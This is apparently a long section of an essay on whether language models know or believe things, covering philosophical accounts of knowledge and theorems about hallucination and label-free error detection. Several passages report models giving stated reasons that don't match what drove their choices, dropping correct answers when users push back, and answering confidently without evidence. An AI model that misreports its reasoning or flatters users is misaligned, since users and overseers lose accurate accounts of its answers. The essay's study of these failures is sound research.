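log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃ + b₄d₄,

where each weight b shows how strongly an attribute influences the choices. For example, suppose that b₀ is 0 and the weights are 2 for efficacy, 1 for safety, and 0.5 for each of the others. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and durability, and drug B is one level better on safety. The sum is 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 82% that the model chooses A. Efficacy contributes most to that choice, so Freedman and Toni would count it as the driver. If the model chose A but named durability, its stated reason wouldn't match.

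On new problems, the formula predicted the models' choices 80.4% of the time, so the choices were far from random and similar differences tended to have similar effects. But the attribute a model named matched the one inferred to have driven its choice only about 61% of the time. Naming one of the four attributes at random would match about 25% of the time, and naming any attribute that favoured the choice would do better. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models almost never named the replacement.

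Freedman and Toni call this pattern "superficial belief". The pattern is some evidence for stable priorities, but a priority is not a belief that something is true. The formula also doesn't directly show how the model chose. It got about one choice in five wrong, so some of the mismatches may be due to mistakes in the formula rather than in the model's stated reasons.

The evidence on coherence is less favourable. Freedman and Toni found in 2025 that the probabilities models report for claims violate basic axioms of probability. People's reported probabilities often violate them too, so this alone doesn't show that models lack beliefs.

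### The charge of a category mistake

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against using words like "knows" and "believes" too freely. A model may have learned that "Burundi" is a likely continuation of "The country to the south of Rwanda is", but Shanahan argued that this is different from knowing that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. He thought that having beliefs about the world requires being able to update them on evidence from it, and that a model on its own can't do this. He saw a better case for ascribing beliefs to systems that combine a model with cameras or other sources of information.

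Shanahan is right that knowing how a sentence is likely to continue differs from knowing the fact it states, but it takes evidence to show which kind of knowledge a particular model has. A model that had learned only the likely continuation should struggle to say which border a driver would reach by going south from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, unless its training text answered a very similar question.

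Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) go further in *The Epistemological AI Turn*, arguing that attributing human-like knowledge to models is a category mistake. They start from the traditional analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. On their account, belief is the mental stance of taking a proposition to be true, and only people and some animals have it. They object that Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions concern the model's internal functioning, not justification. They conclude that models lack belief, justification and truth.

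Krzanowski and Lipińska's conclusion about truth doesn't seem right, because they accept the correspondence theory, under which the answer "Canberra" is as true from a model as it is from an Australian. Their claim that a model can't evaluate the truth of its own claims in the way a person can is more plausible, but it is about justification.

Krzanowski and Lipińska's point about belief depends on how they use the word. If only something with a mind can believe, and machines have no minds, then nothing found inside a model could count as evidence of belief. Such evidence then can't refute the second premise, but only because the premise assumes an answer to the question Goldstein and Levinstein were investigating. Krzanowski and Lipińska allow that future systems might meet the traditional standard, and that the standard itself might be too narrow.

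### Indifference to truth

A different criticism draws on Harry Frankfurt's book *On Bullshit* (2005), which distinguishes lying from bullshit. A liar cares about the truth because she wants to hide it, whereas a bullshitter wants to make an impression and doesn't care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this distinction to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They call speech "soft" bullshit if the speaker has no concern for the truth, and "hard" bullshit if the speaker also wants to mislead people about his aims. They argue that ChatGPT's outputs are at least soft bullshit.

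*The Polite Liar* attributes the problem to training on people's preferences. Raters tend to favour full and confident replies, so the model learns to produce them whether or not it has evidence. In a 2024 exchange, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo, and it answered 3:47 pm. When the user asked whether it was sure, it replied that it had no way to tell the time.

The Tokyo answer fits Frankfurt's description well, but that doesn't mean every answer does. Raters often know the right answer and reward it. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose solutions a program can check, so the reward depends directly on being correct. An answer can also be sensitive to the facts in Nozick's sense, as "Canberra" is to where Australia put its capital a century ago. The Tokyo reply, however, would probably have been the same at any hour of the day.

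Some people object that only something with aims of its own can be indifferent to the truth. *The Polite Liar* replies that bullshit is a way of producing claims and needs no bullshitter. That seems reasonable, but it means the charge of bullshit doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs. Human bullshitters have beliefs but don't let them constrain what they say. A model that represented the right answer internally but wrote something more pleasing would be in a similar position. It would fail the condition of use even if its internal states were accurate.

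### Knowing without believing

The first premise, that knowledge requires belief, has its own counterexamples. In 1966, Colin Radford described a French-Canadian called Jean who insists he has never learned any English history. Asked when Elizabeth I died, Jean says 1603 but thinks he is guessing. He once learned the date and has forgotten doing so. Radford argued that Jean knows when Elizabeth died even though he doesn't believe she died in 1603.

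Ordinary judgement gives Radford some support. Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel tested similar cases on people in experiments published in 2013. Many more people said an unconfident student knew the date than said she believed it. David Rose and Jonathan Schaffer replied that the student does believe it in another sense, because she has the information stored and can use it, even though she isn't consciously confident.

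This reply defends the first premise but somewhat weakens the second. Models plausibly have no beliefs if belief requires conscious confidence, but Jean seems to know the date without such confidence. If belief requires only stored information that can guide an answer, Jean believes the date, but a language model may well have beliefs of that kind too. The argument needs one sense of "belief" that makes both premises true, and neither of these clearly does.

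Another kind of knowledge may not require belief in the ordinary sense. Most English speakers follow grammatical rules they can't state, and linguists call this tacit knowledge. In 1981 Gareth Evans imagined a tiny language with ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences. One speaker has learned each sentence separately, while another has learned the twenty words and how to combine them. Both understand all hundred sentences, but if an injury made the second speaker forget one name, she would lose ten sentences at once. Martin Davies developed the idea that tacit knowledge of a rule is a single internal state that explains a pattern of behaviour.

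Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge in Davies's sense. For the Australian example, the question would be whether a single internal state produces the answer "Canberra" however the question is worded, or whether the model has learned a separate association for each wording. Answering this doesn't require deciding whether the model consciously assents to anything.

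### Knowledge in books and instruments

In his lecture "Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject" (1967), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that knowledge does not need a knower. He distinguished three worlds: physical things, experiences and other states of mind, and the content of theories, arguments and books. He thought a book of logarithms that a computer calculated and printed would contain knowledge even if nobody ever read it, because somebody could.

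Popper illustrated the independence of this third world with two imagined disasters. In the first, people lose all their machines and all memory of how to use them, but they keep their libraries and the ability to learn from them, so civilisation might eventually recover. In the second, the libraries are destroyed too, and recovery takes thousands of years. The difference in outcome comes from what is in the books, not in anyone's head.

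Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, places the knowledge of language models in Popper's third world. We say that a text contains knowledge without supposing that it believes or doubts anything, and Broersen thinks we should talk about models in the same way. He considers the traditional analysis of knowledge unsuitable for models because it relies on notions such as commitment, which make sense only for people.

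But Popper's notion of knowledge is much broader than the one in the argument. His third world contains false theories as well as true ones, so by his standard a library of medieval astronomy contains a great deal of knowledge about the planets. A person who says that the model knows the capital of Australia means that it has got the capital right, which Popper's notion doesn't require.

Instruments come closer to ordinary knowledge in this respect, because the reading on a working thermometer depends on the actual temperature. Fred Dretske held in 1981 that a state carries the information that something is so only if, under the right background conditions, the state makes it certain. A thermometer can meet this standard, but Dretske did not conclude that it knows the temperature. Although his account was built around instruments and signals, he still required belief, defining knowledge as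 belief caused by such information.

Krzanowski and Lipińska respond to the difficulty with a separate term, "knowledgeS", where the S means simulated. KnowledgeS includes the tokens, words and sentences that a model has correlated in its training data, and the statistical process that replaces justification. It excludes belief, reasons, lived experience, conscience and any direct contact with reality. They describe it as a different kind of knowledge, not a lesser one.

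The word "knowledgeS" avoids confusing models with people, but it has two problems. Krzanowski and Lipińska first apply it to a model's outputs and later to the correlations inside the model, and these can differ. When a search tool finds "Canberra" on a web page, the answer appears in the output even if no correlation inside the model would have produced it. The word also loses a distinction that people ordinarily make with "know". DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, drawing on correlations in its training text just as it would have for the capital of France. It is useful to say that the model knows the capital but not the birthday, and there is no obvious way to say this with "knowledgeS".

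### Five definitions, and what people think of them

Fierro and colleagues turned five philosophical accounts of knowledge into conditions that researchers could test on a model. They also asked people to rate a plain-English version of each from 1 (disagree completely) to 5 (agree completely). In the table, ratings of 4 and 5 count as agreement, and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Account | What a model must do to know a claim | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
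|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | Be confident of the true claim, accept everything that follows from it, and accept nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of the true claim and have a justification for it that people can at least partly trace | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as a basic state | Have the claim in its "knowledge bank" | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
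| Intellectual virtue | Be confident of the true claim only because of truthfulness | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct predictions | Probably meet the first definition both for the claim and for relevant claims that follow from it | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

Four of the five definitions require belief, but Fierro and colleagues define belief only as high confidence in a claim compared with the alternatives. A model that strongly favours "Canberra" over "Sydney" therefore believes that Canberra is the capital, and the second premise of the argument is false on this definition. Krzanowski and Lipińska would answer that this is not what they mean by belief.

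Llama-3 didn't meet the first definition in the platypus case, but people wouldn't meet it either. The definition requires anyone who knows the axioms of arithmetic to believe every theorem that follows from them, including ones that mathematicians haven't proved yet.

Fierro and colleagues take the third definition from Timothy Williamson, who thinks that knowledge is more basic than belief and that nobody can define it in simpler terms. But Williamson accepts that people can know only what is true, whereas a knowledge bank might contain falsehoods. If the bank is everything the model outputs, the wrong answer "3 July" would count as knowledge of Kalai's birthday. Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition in that form. They also attribute the second definition to Robert Nozick, although his own theory was about tracking the truth and had no separate justification condition.

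A researcher could test for justification by checking a model's reasoning, as Fierro and colleagues did for the platypus, or by tracing the answer to a training text that clearly states it. Testing for intellectual virtue is harder. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether a model's internal states distinguish reliable training text from unreliable text. They also mention a study that discards facts the model can still predict when an essential part of the question is missing. If a model answers "Canberra" to a question that doesn't name the country, the answer is probably a guess.

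The survey had 105 respondents. About half were philosophers and just over a third, about 38, were computer scientists, so one computer scientist could move that group's figures by more than two percentage points. All the respondents were volunteers, and the researchers recruited them mainly through mailing lists and research groups. The wording may also have affected the results. The statement about true belief left out the requirement to accept all consequences, and the statement about correct predictions used the word "useful", which may have put some people off.

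Philosophers were also much more sceptical than computer scientists about whether models know things:

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they have it in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |

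Only 22% of philosophers and 7% of computer scientists denied that anything non-human can know, though some respondents may have had animals in mind. The survey doesn't show why most philosophers denied that models know things. They might have thought that models lack beliefs, or that models have beliefs without justification. The answers date from 2024 or earlier, and opinions may have changed as models have improved.

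### Where the disagreement is about words

Statistical descriptions of models can meet the same resistance as talk of belief. In the comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a speaker tries to describe some measurements from a language model, and the audience raises three objections to the wording, none of which concerns what was measured. They reject "belief-like representation", then "risk representations" because models don't feel things, and then "pseudo-probability representations" because someone worries that "representation" implies intent.

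Much of the argument over whether language models have beliefs is about what to call their internal states. Suppose two researchers agree that a model has an accurate internal state that guides its answers, and that the model has no conscious experience, but only one of them calls the state a belief. They would make the same predictions about every output, so no experiment could settle their dispute. David Chalmers has proposed the term "quasi-belief" so that people can discuss such states without first deciding whether they are real beliefs.

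The dispute becomes factual when people expect different behaviour from the model. Someone who says that a model knows the capital usually expects it not only to complete one sentence but also to keep the right answer when challenged, use the fact in other tasks, and give the real basis of its answer when asked.

### Keeping an answer under pressure

Suppose that a model correctly names Canberra as the capital of Australia and the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The user has given no evidence, so the model has no good reason to change its answer. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that the assistants they tested often gave up correct answers after such a challenge. Socrates would have recognised the problem, since a true opinion abandoned at the first objection isn't useful for long. Those assistants are old now, but the test still makes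 sense for newer ones.

A model shouldn't always stick to its answer, though. If the user pasted in a new law moving Australia's capital to Melbourne, a rational agent would take it seriously. The test therefore has to vary how good the user's reason is, and a model that knew the answer would respond more to evidence than to insistence.

Testing a model's consistency with ordinary questions also tests its ability, since it may change its answer just because the subject is hard for it. Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues avoid this in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* by writing multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, so the model can't get the first choice wrong. They then extend the conversation and check whether the model's later answers are consistent with that choice.

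### Using a fact in more than one place

A person who learns that Lionel Messi has joined a team in another country will also update her beliefs about which league he plays in and probably where he lives. Fierro and colleagues describe tests of whether a model's answers change in the same way. Researchers alter the model's weights so that it names a new team, then ask about the league and the country. If only the answer about the team changes, the edit has changed one response without changing the model's broader representation of Messi.

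A language model can also recall a fact when asked about it in one direction but not in the other. In a 2023 paper on what they called the reversal curse, Lukas Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" correctly 79% of the time, but reversed questions such as "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" 33% of the time. People might also find the second question harder, because few have heard of Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but a person who can name her as Cruise's mother should at least recognise the connection when someone mentions her.

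Broersen argues that the separation is much deeper. In classical AI, a knowledge-based system is a program that chooses its actions by consulting stored facts, so its behaviour changes when the facts change. Broersen claims that chatbots never work this way. They can state all the rules of chess and then make an illegal move, or apologise for a mistake and repeat it in the next reply. He also got a chatbot to agree that it should comply with users' special requests, then asked it to stop responding, which it could not do. He concedes that this example may look unfair, since the software forces a chatbot to reply.

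Broersen's main argument is a thought experiment in which a model is trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but record games played correctly. The model would state the wrong rules when asked for them but follow the right ones when playing, and nothing in its training would make its statements match its play. Broersen concludes that an ordinary model's statements agree with its behaviour only because the people who wrote its training text knew the rules and followed them.

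This shows that training could separate what a model states from what it does. It doesn't show that the two are separate in every model, because using one representation for both might be efficient for a network trained on ordinary chess books. An illegal move may also mean that the model lost track of a piece, as people sometimes do when they play without a board.

Another 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues found that a fact stated in training text can affect a model's behaviour. They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German, but included no examples of Pangolin's replies. When they later prompted a model to reply as Pangolin, it often answered in German. This worked only when the training text described Pangolin in many different wordings.

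### Giving the real basis of an answer

A person who knows something can often say how she knows it, and others can then check whether her source was good. Freedman and Toni's results suggest that a model's stated reasons are less dependable, and more reasoning did not always help. When the models reasoned more on the drug problems, the share of stated reasons that matched the inferred driver rose from 67% to 72% for GPT-5-mini but fell from 53% to 42% for Ministral-3-14B.

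The difference can matter even when the answer is correct. Suppose the pharmacist asks a model for a child's dose and gets one with an explanation that it was based on the child's weight. She checks the weight, finds it correct and accepts the dose. If the model had repeated the most common dose in its training text, she would have checked the wrong thing. She could find out by asking again with a very different weight. If the dose should change but doesn't, it wasn't based on the weight.

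## What can be established about validity without outside labels

A pharmacist who doubts a model's answer about a dose can look it up in a reference book. But a person wrote that book, and if she doubts it too, she can only turn to another book, a colleague or her own memory. Philosophers have long argued from cases like this that nobody can compare a claim with reality, only with other claims. A language model without tools seems even worse off, since it can check one of its outputs only by producing another. Computer scientists have recently proved several results about what can and can't be learned by checking outputs against each other.

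### Comparing claims with other claims

The logic handbook that Gottlob Jäsche compiled for Immanuel Kant gives a short version of the argument. Truth is the agreement of a judgement with its object. To compare the two, I have to form another judgement about the object, so I only ever find out whether "my cognition of the object agrees with my cognition of the object". The handbook compares this to a man in court whose only witness is a stranger, and the stranger tries to prove his own credibility by vouching for the man who called him. Asking a model whether its answer "Sydney" was correct can be a bit like this, because the reply comes from the same weights as the answer.

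Vanzo, in *Kant, Skepticism, and the Comparison Argument*, describes how differently philosophers have reacted to the comparison argument. Sextus Empiricus concluded that we can't tell true judgements from false ones. Hilary Putnam found this unacceptable and concluded that truth isn't correspondence. George Berkeley concluded that objects aren't independent of our minds, which would let us compare our judgements with them. Vanzo argues that Kant also responded with a form of idealism, and that Kant kept the definition of truth as agreement. Kant states this definition in at least eleven sentences from 1781 onwards. He denied only that it provides a test that works for every claim.

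Putnam's conclusion doesn't follow from the argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discussing a version of the argument by Otto Neurath and Carl Hempel, points out that a claim may correspond to reality even if nobody can know that it does. A coherence theorist therefore needs a further premise. One candidate is that a sentence is true under whatever conditions lead speakers to assert it, and that speakers can recognise only whether a sentence fits their other beliefs. Nobody will ever have evidence of exactly how many sentences Jane Austen wrote on 17 November 1807, so on this view no claim about the number is true. Most people would say that there was a number but we can't find it out. A model asked for the number should reply "I don't know", and this output is valid even though no one could supply the right answer.

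An online forum post, *Why I Reject the Correspondence Theory of Truth*, restates the comparison argument in terms of models, meaning representations in general. Someone who says that a drawing puts a scar on the wrong side of a face is comparing the drawing with what they see, which is also a representation. The post concludes that we should call a representation true if acting on it succeeds, since action at least puts us in contact with the world. The first commenter replied that people learn whether an action succeeded by observing the result, which is another comparison between representations. Volpe argues more generally that defining truth by what people could find out doesn't make the truth any easier to find out, unless only what people can actually verify counts as true.

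Coherence is still useful as a test of truth. *Coherence Theory of Truth*, an encyclopedia article, describes an argument that it is the only test for claims about the past. Nobody can now compare the claim that the battle of Hastings took place in 1066 with the battle itself, only with documents, history books and works of art. Incoherence can even prove that some claims are false. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, a person could tell that at least two were wrong without knowing anything about Kalai.

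Passing the test proves much less. An objection that goes back to Bertrand Russell in 1907 is that even a false claim, such as "Jane Austen was hanged for murder", coheres with some set of claims. A language model could easily write such a set, with a matching trial date, judge and newspaper report. Coherence theorists answer that only coherence with what people believe counts, and nobody believes that story. This answer protects their definition of truth, but it means that anyone testing the story has to look outside it.

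Agreement is better evidence when the sources are independent. Two strangers who each picked a day of the year at random would match only about once in 365 tries. If they both give the same birthday for Kalai, their answers probably have a common source, which may be the facts or a web page with a mistake on it. Two language models could agree on a wrong date just because both learned it from that page.

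Some outputs can be checked without an outside label. Anyone can count the D's in LADDER by reading the question, and a short calculation shows that 17 is prime. The theorems below mainly concern claims about facts such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from the question or by logic.

### Sorting outputs by their probability

A pretrained model gives every text a probability, so one simple test of validity is to accept texts with a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that when this test works badly, the model must also produce errors.

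They call the task Is-It-Valid. As before, let p be the distribution of the training text and q the model's own distribution. V is the set of valid texts, E is the set of errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in them. An examiner tosses a coin. On heads she draws a text from p, which the theorem assumes to contain no errors, and on tails she picks an error at random, with each error equally likely. The test accepts a text x as valid if q(x) is greater than 1/|E| and otherwise rejects it as an error. This threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote nothing but errors and wrote them all equally often. The theorem is

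err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The terms are as follows:

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the probability that the test misjudges the examiner's text.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts for each possible error. It is small for birthdays, because most dates are wrong.
- δ is the difference between two shares: the share of the training text that the model rates above the threshold, and the share of the model's own writing that it rates above the threshold.

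Suppose that the test misjudges a quarter of the examiner's texts, that there is one valid text for every 200 errors, and that the two shares differ by two percentage points. Then

err ≥ 2 × 0.25 − 0.005 − 0.02 = 0.475,

so at least 47.5% of what the model writes is erroneous.

The proof covers the two kinds of mistake the test can make. The first is accepting an error, which happens when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. The examiner picks each error with probability 1/(2|E|), so the model produces an accepted error more than twice as often as she picks it. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

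The other mistake is rejecting a valid text. Suppose valid texts below the threshold make up a share s of the training text. They add s/2 to err_iiv, because the examiner draws from the training text half the time. At least s − δ of the model's writing must also lie below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are at most |V| of them and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least s − δ − |V|/|E|, must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

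A birthday that never appears in the training text is an example. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 are wrong, and the valid outputs are the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that people who write about this birthday always give the date, and that the model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. Each date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the test rejects them all. It classifies every error correctly but misclassifies the true date, so err_iiv is 0.5. No text is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem's lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, and the actual rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

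If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. The test still rejects the true date, so err_iiv is still 0.5. But all of the model's writing is above the threshold and none of the training text is, so δ is 1. The right-hand side of the theorem falls slightly below zero, so the theorem no longer implies that the model makes any errors.

### Why pretraining keeps δ small

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a weak measure of calibration and compare the model to a weather forecaster. At a minimum, a forecaster's average stated chance of rain should match the share of days on which it rains. Similarly, δ is small if the texts the model rates as likely appear in its output about as often as in the training text.

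Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the texts above the threshold were too rare in the model's writing, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor, slightly above 1, and then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 1 would reduce the loss. If they were too common, a factor slightly below 1 would reduce it. A network flexible enough to make this adjustment will therefore have a small δ once training has reduced the loss as far as small changes can. Kalai and colleagues also reprint a 2023 comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training.

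This kind of calibration differs from agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. An auditor could estimate δ without knowing which outputs are true, by comparing samples of the training text with samples of the model's writing. A model that always abstains has a large δ on questions that people usually answer, but it hasn't overstated its confidence. Kalai and colleagues write that well-behaved models should be poorly calibrated, meaning that these models should differ from the training text in ways like this.

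The theorem gives only a minimum error rate, and the true rate can be much higher. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Canberra", 60% of the time and "Sydney" 40% of the time, and there are a thousand possible wrong answers, including "Sydney". The test accepts "Sydney" but rejects the other 999 errors, so it rarely misjudges the examiner's texts. The theorem's minimum is therefore below zero, even though the model is wrong 40% of the time. The examiner's errors are chosen at random, while users see the errors the model is most likely to produce, which are often harder to recognise.

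### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues also give a minimum hallucination rate that depends on how often the facts appear in the training text. If 20% of the birthday facts in that text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthdays.

The model may remember a fact that appears only once in its training data, but the number of such facts indicates how many never appeared. Alan Turing used the same idea to estimate the probability that the next item in a sample will be of a new kind. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings were of species she saw only once, the chance that her next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. Kalai and colleagues begin their proof from this estimate.

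The full statement has several corrections. Let sr be the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer other than "I don't know", divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays m is 364. With N at 100 million and sr at 0.20, the corrections before δ are about 0.005 and 0.015, which leaves a minimum of about 18% minus δ. With only 10,000 examples, the third term alone is about 0.90, and the formula says nothing. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method that keeps δ at zero and, in the larger case, has an error rate of at most about 20.1%, so the minimum can't be much higher.

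The theorem assumes that each correct answer is random and unrelated to the others, which suits birthdays but not the plurals of nouns. It isn't useful for capitals, because nearly all of them appear many times and sr is close to zero. But a low sr doesn't guarantee few errors. A publication usually appears in several places, including web pages and reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

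A model can also make errors when it isn't missing any facts. In the 1980s and 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't correctly complete both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", because it uses only the words "out of" in each case. If both prompts are equally common and the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. Modern networks process text as tokens rather than individual letters, which makes counting letters difficult. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three D's in DEEPSEEK in each of ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

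These results don't make hallucination inevitable. They apply to pretrained models with a small δ, and developers can change a model afterwards. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A more useful program would need to abstain only where it would otherwise be wrong, and the theorems don't show how to recognise those cases.

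### Learning from true statements alone

The Is-It-Valid examiner knows which texts are errors, but errors in pretraining text aren't marked. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that for most collections of possible worlds, a program can't learn to recognise errors from true statements alone, however many it studies.

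Hallucination detection can be modelled as a game that never ends. The game has a list of possible worlds, each consisting of the statements that would be true in it, and one of them, K, is the actual world. At every step, a detector receives a statement from K. Statements may repeat, but every statement in K eventually appears. The detector can also check whether a given statement belongs to a particular world on the list, or to G, the set of everything the language model outputs. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates, which here means that G contains at least one statement outside K. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some step onwards, even if it can never determine that it has reached that step.

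A lottery shows how this can be impossible. Let the number n stand for the statement that the lottery has a ticket numbered n. The possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, and the world containing all whole numbers from 1 up. The language model outputs every number, so it hallucinates in every finite world but not in the infinite one.

Suppose that some detector always succeeded. An opponent could show it ticket 1 again and again. If this went on forever, the lottery would have one ticket and the model would be hallucinating, so the detector must eventually guess "hallucinates". When it does, the opponent switches to ticket 2. The examples now fit a lottery with two tickets, so the detector must again guess "hallucinates" at some point, and the opponent then moves on to ticket 3. If the opponent continues like this, every number eventually appears. The lottery is therefore infinite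 and the model makes no errors, but the detector has guessed "hallucinates" infinitely many times, so no detector can always succeed.

The lottery works as a counterexample because it allows infinitely many possible worlds. If everyone knew that it had at most a million tickets, the detector could guess "hallucinates" from the start, because the model also outputs numbers above a million.

Karbasi and colleagues prove in general that a detector exists exactly when a program could identify the actual world, K, from the same examples. A program that has identified K can go through the possible statements one by one and look for any that the model outputs but K doesn't contain. Conversely, suppose that a detector exists. A program can discard every world that lacks one of the examples it has seen. This never removes a world that contains all of K and something more, so the program also runs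 the detector on each world, treating that world as a language model's output. The detector eventually reports hallucinations in each of these oversized worlds. The program chooses the first world on the list that passes both checks, and in the long run this is K.

Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that such identification is possible exactly when every possible world contains a finite set of statements that is not also contained in a smaller possible world. The infinite lottery has no such set, because any finite collection of its tickets is also contained in a lottery that stops at the highest-numbered one.

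Some infinite collections meet Angluin's condition. Suppose each possible world is the set of all multiples of some number. If the examples so far are 12, 18 and 30, their greatest common divisor is 6, so the detector can guess that the actual world is the multiples of 6. If 20 then appears, the divisor falls to 2. The divisor can fall only finitely many times, and the guess is correct once the smallest number in the actual world has appeared. Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly say that no detector exists for this collection.

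Producing true statements can be easier than detecting false ones. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that when every possible set of true statements is infinite, a program can always eventually produce only true statements it hasn't seen. For example, a lottery might have a ticket for every number, or for every number except one. A program that always names a number higher than any it has seen or named will eventually pass any missing number and make no mistakes after that. But no detector can always tell whether a model that outputs every number is hallucinating, because a ticket that hasn't been seen yet may still turn up.

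This is consistent with the claim by Kalai and colleagues that generating valid outputs is harder than classifying them, because the generation tasks differ. Their pretrained model has to match the whole range of the training text, while the lottery program only has to find a safe supply of numbers. A chatbot that worked like the lottery program would stick to subjects on which it couldn't be wrong, and would be no help with most questions.

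### What labelled falsehoods add

Karbasi and colleagues then change the game so that the detector eventually sees every possible statement, labeled true or false. A simple detector now succeeds for any list of worlds. It checks whether the model outputs each statement labeled false. It guesses that the model does not hallucinate until it finds a false statement that the model outputs, and from then on it guesses that the model does.

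If the model makes no errors, this detector is right at every step. If the model makes an error, the label for that statement arrives after a finite time, and the detector is right from then on. In a lottery with 500 tickets, for example, the detector needs only the label "false" on ticket 501 to catch a model that outputs every number. It doesn't need to identify which world is the actual one.

Once the detector has found a false statement among the model's outputs, no later example can change its guess. Until then, the guess is provisional, because the next label may reveal an error.

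Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training on human feedback. That seems too strong, since the theorem assumes that somebody correctly labels every possible statement, and human raters label only a small sample and make mistakes. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a detector needs and what happens when some are wrong. The theorem also does not solve Kant's problem, because it assumes the labels are correct without explaining how anyone established that.

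Both results concern a model's whole set of outputs rather than a single answer. In the game, the detector has to decide whether that set contains even one false statement, and any general chatbot's almost certainly does. The impossibility theorem doesn't rule out a filter that catches 95% of false answers, which would be valuable to the pharmacist. Karbasi and colleagues suggest studying detectors that only have to decide whether hallucinations exceed some proportion of the outputs. The theorem gives the detector unlimited time and computing power, so the detector's failure in the lottery case isn't due to a lack of either.

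### Two worlds with the same outputs

A user may care more about whether a model's stated confidence is accurate than about whether the model ever makes errors. In the preprint *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) argues that nobody can guarantee a good estimate of that accuracy without labels.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about the birthdays of little-known people, one question per person, and states 80% confidence each time. In one possible world, 800 of its answers are right. In another, where some of these people were born on different days, only 500 are right. The model has the same weights and gives the same answers in both worlds, but its calibration error, the average difference between its stated confidence and how often it is right, is 0 in the first and 0.3 in the second.

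A method that uses only the questions, the answers and the stated confidence has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same estimate in both. The true value is 0 in the first world and 0.3 in the second, so the estimate's two errors add up to at least 0.3. The best estimate is therefore 0.15, which is wrong by 0.15 in each world. Adding more questions without labels wouldn't reduce this error.

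Wang states a worst case of 0.5, using two worlds whose calibration errors differ by 1. His proof adds the same gap to every level of confidence, which is impossible with a gap of 1, since a model that states 80% confidence can't be right 180% of the time. The worst case can still reach 0.5, because a model that always claims to be 100% sure may be right every time or wrong every time, and no one can tell which from its outputs alone.

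Wang extends the argument to methods that sample further answers, read the model's internal states or ask a second model to judge. The argument holds as long as everything these methods use is the same in both worlds. This is a substantial assumption about a second model, which might have learned from an independent register of births. Its training would then have differed in a world with different birthdays, so its agreement with the first model would be some evidence. To turn that evidence into an estimate, an evaluator would still need some reason to think the second model is reliable.

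Both worlds also have to be possible. Suppose a model gives three different dates for one person's birthday and claims 80% confidence in each. At most one can be right, so the model is overconfident in every possible world. An evaluator can establish this without labels because the answers conflict.

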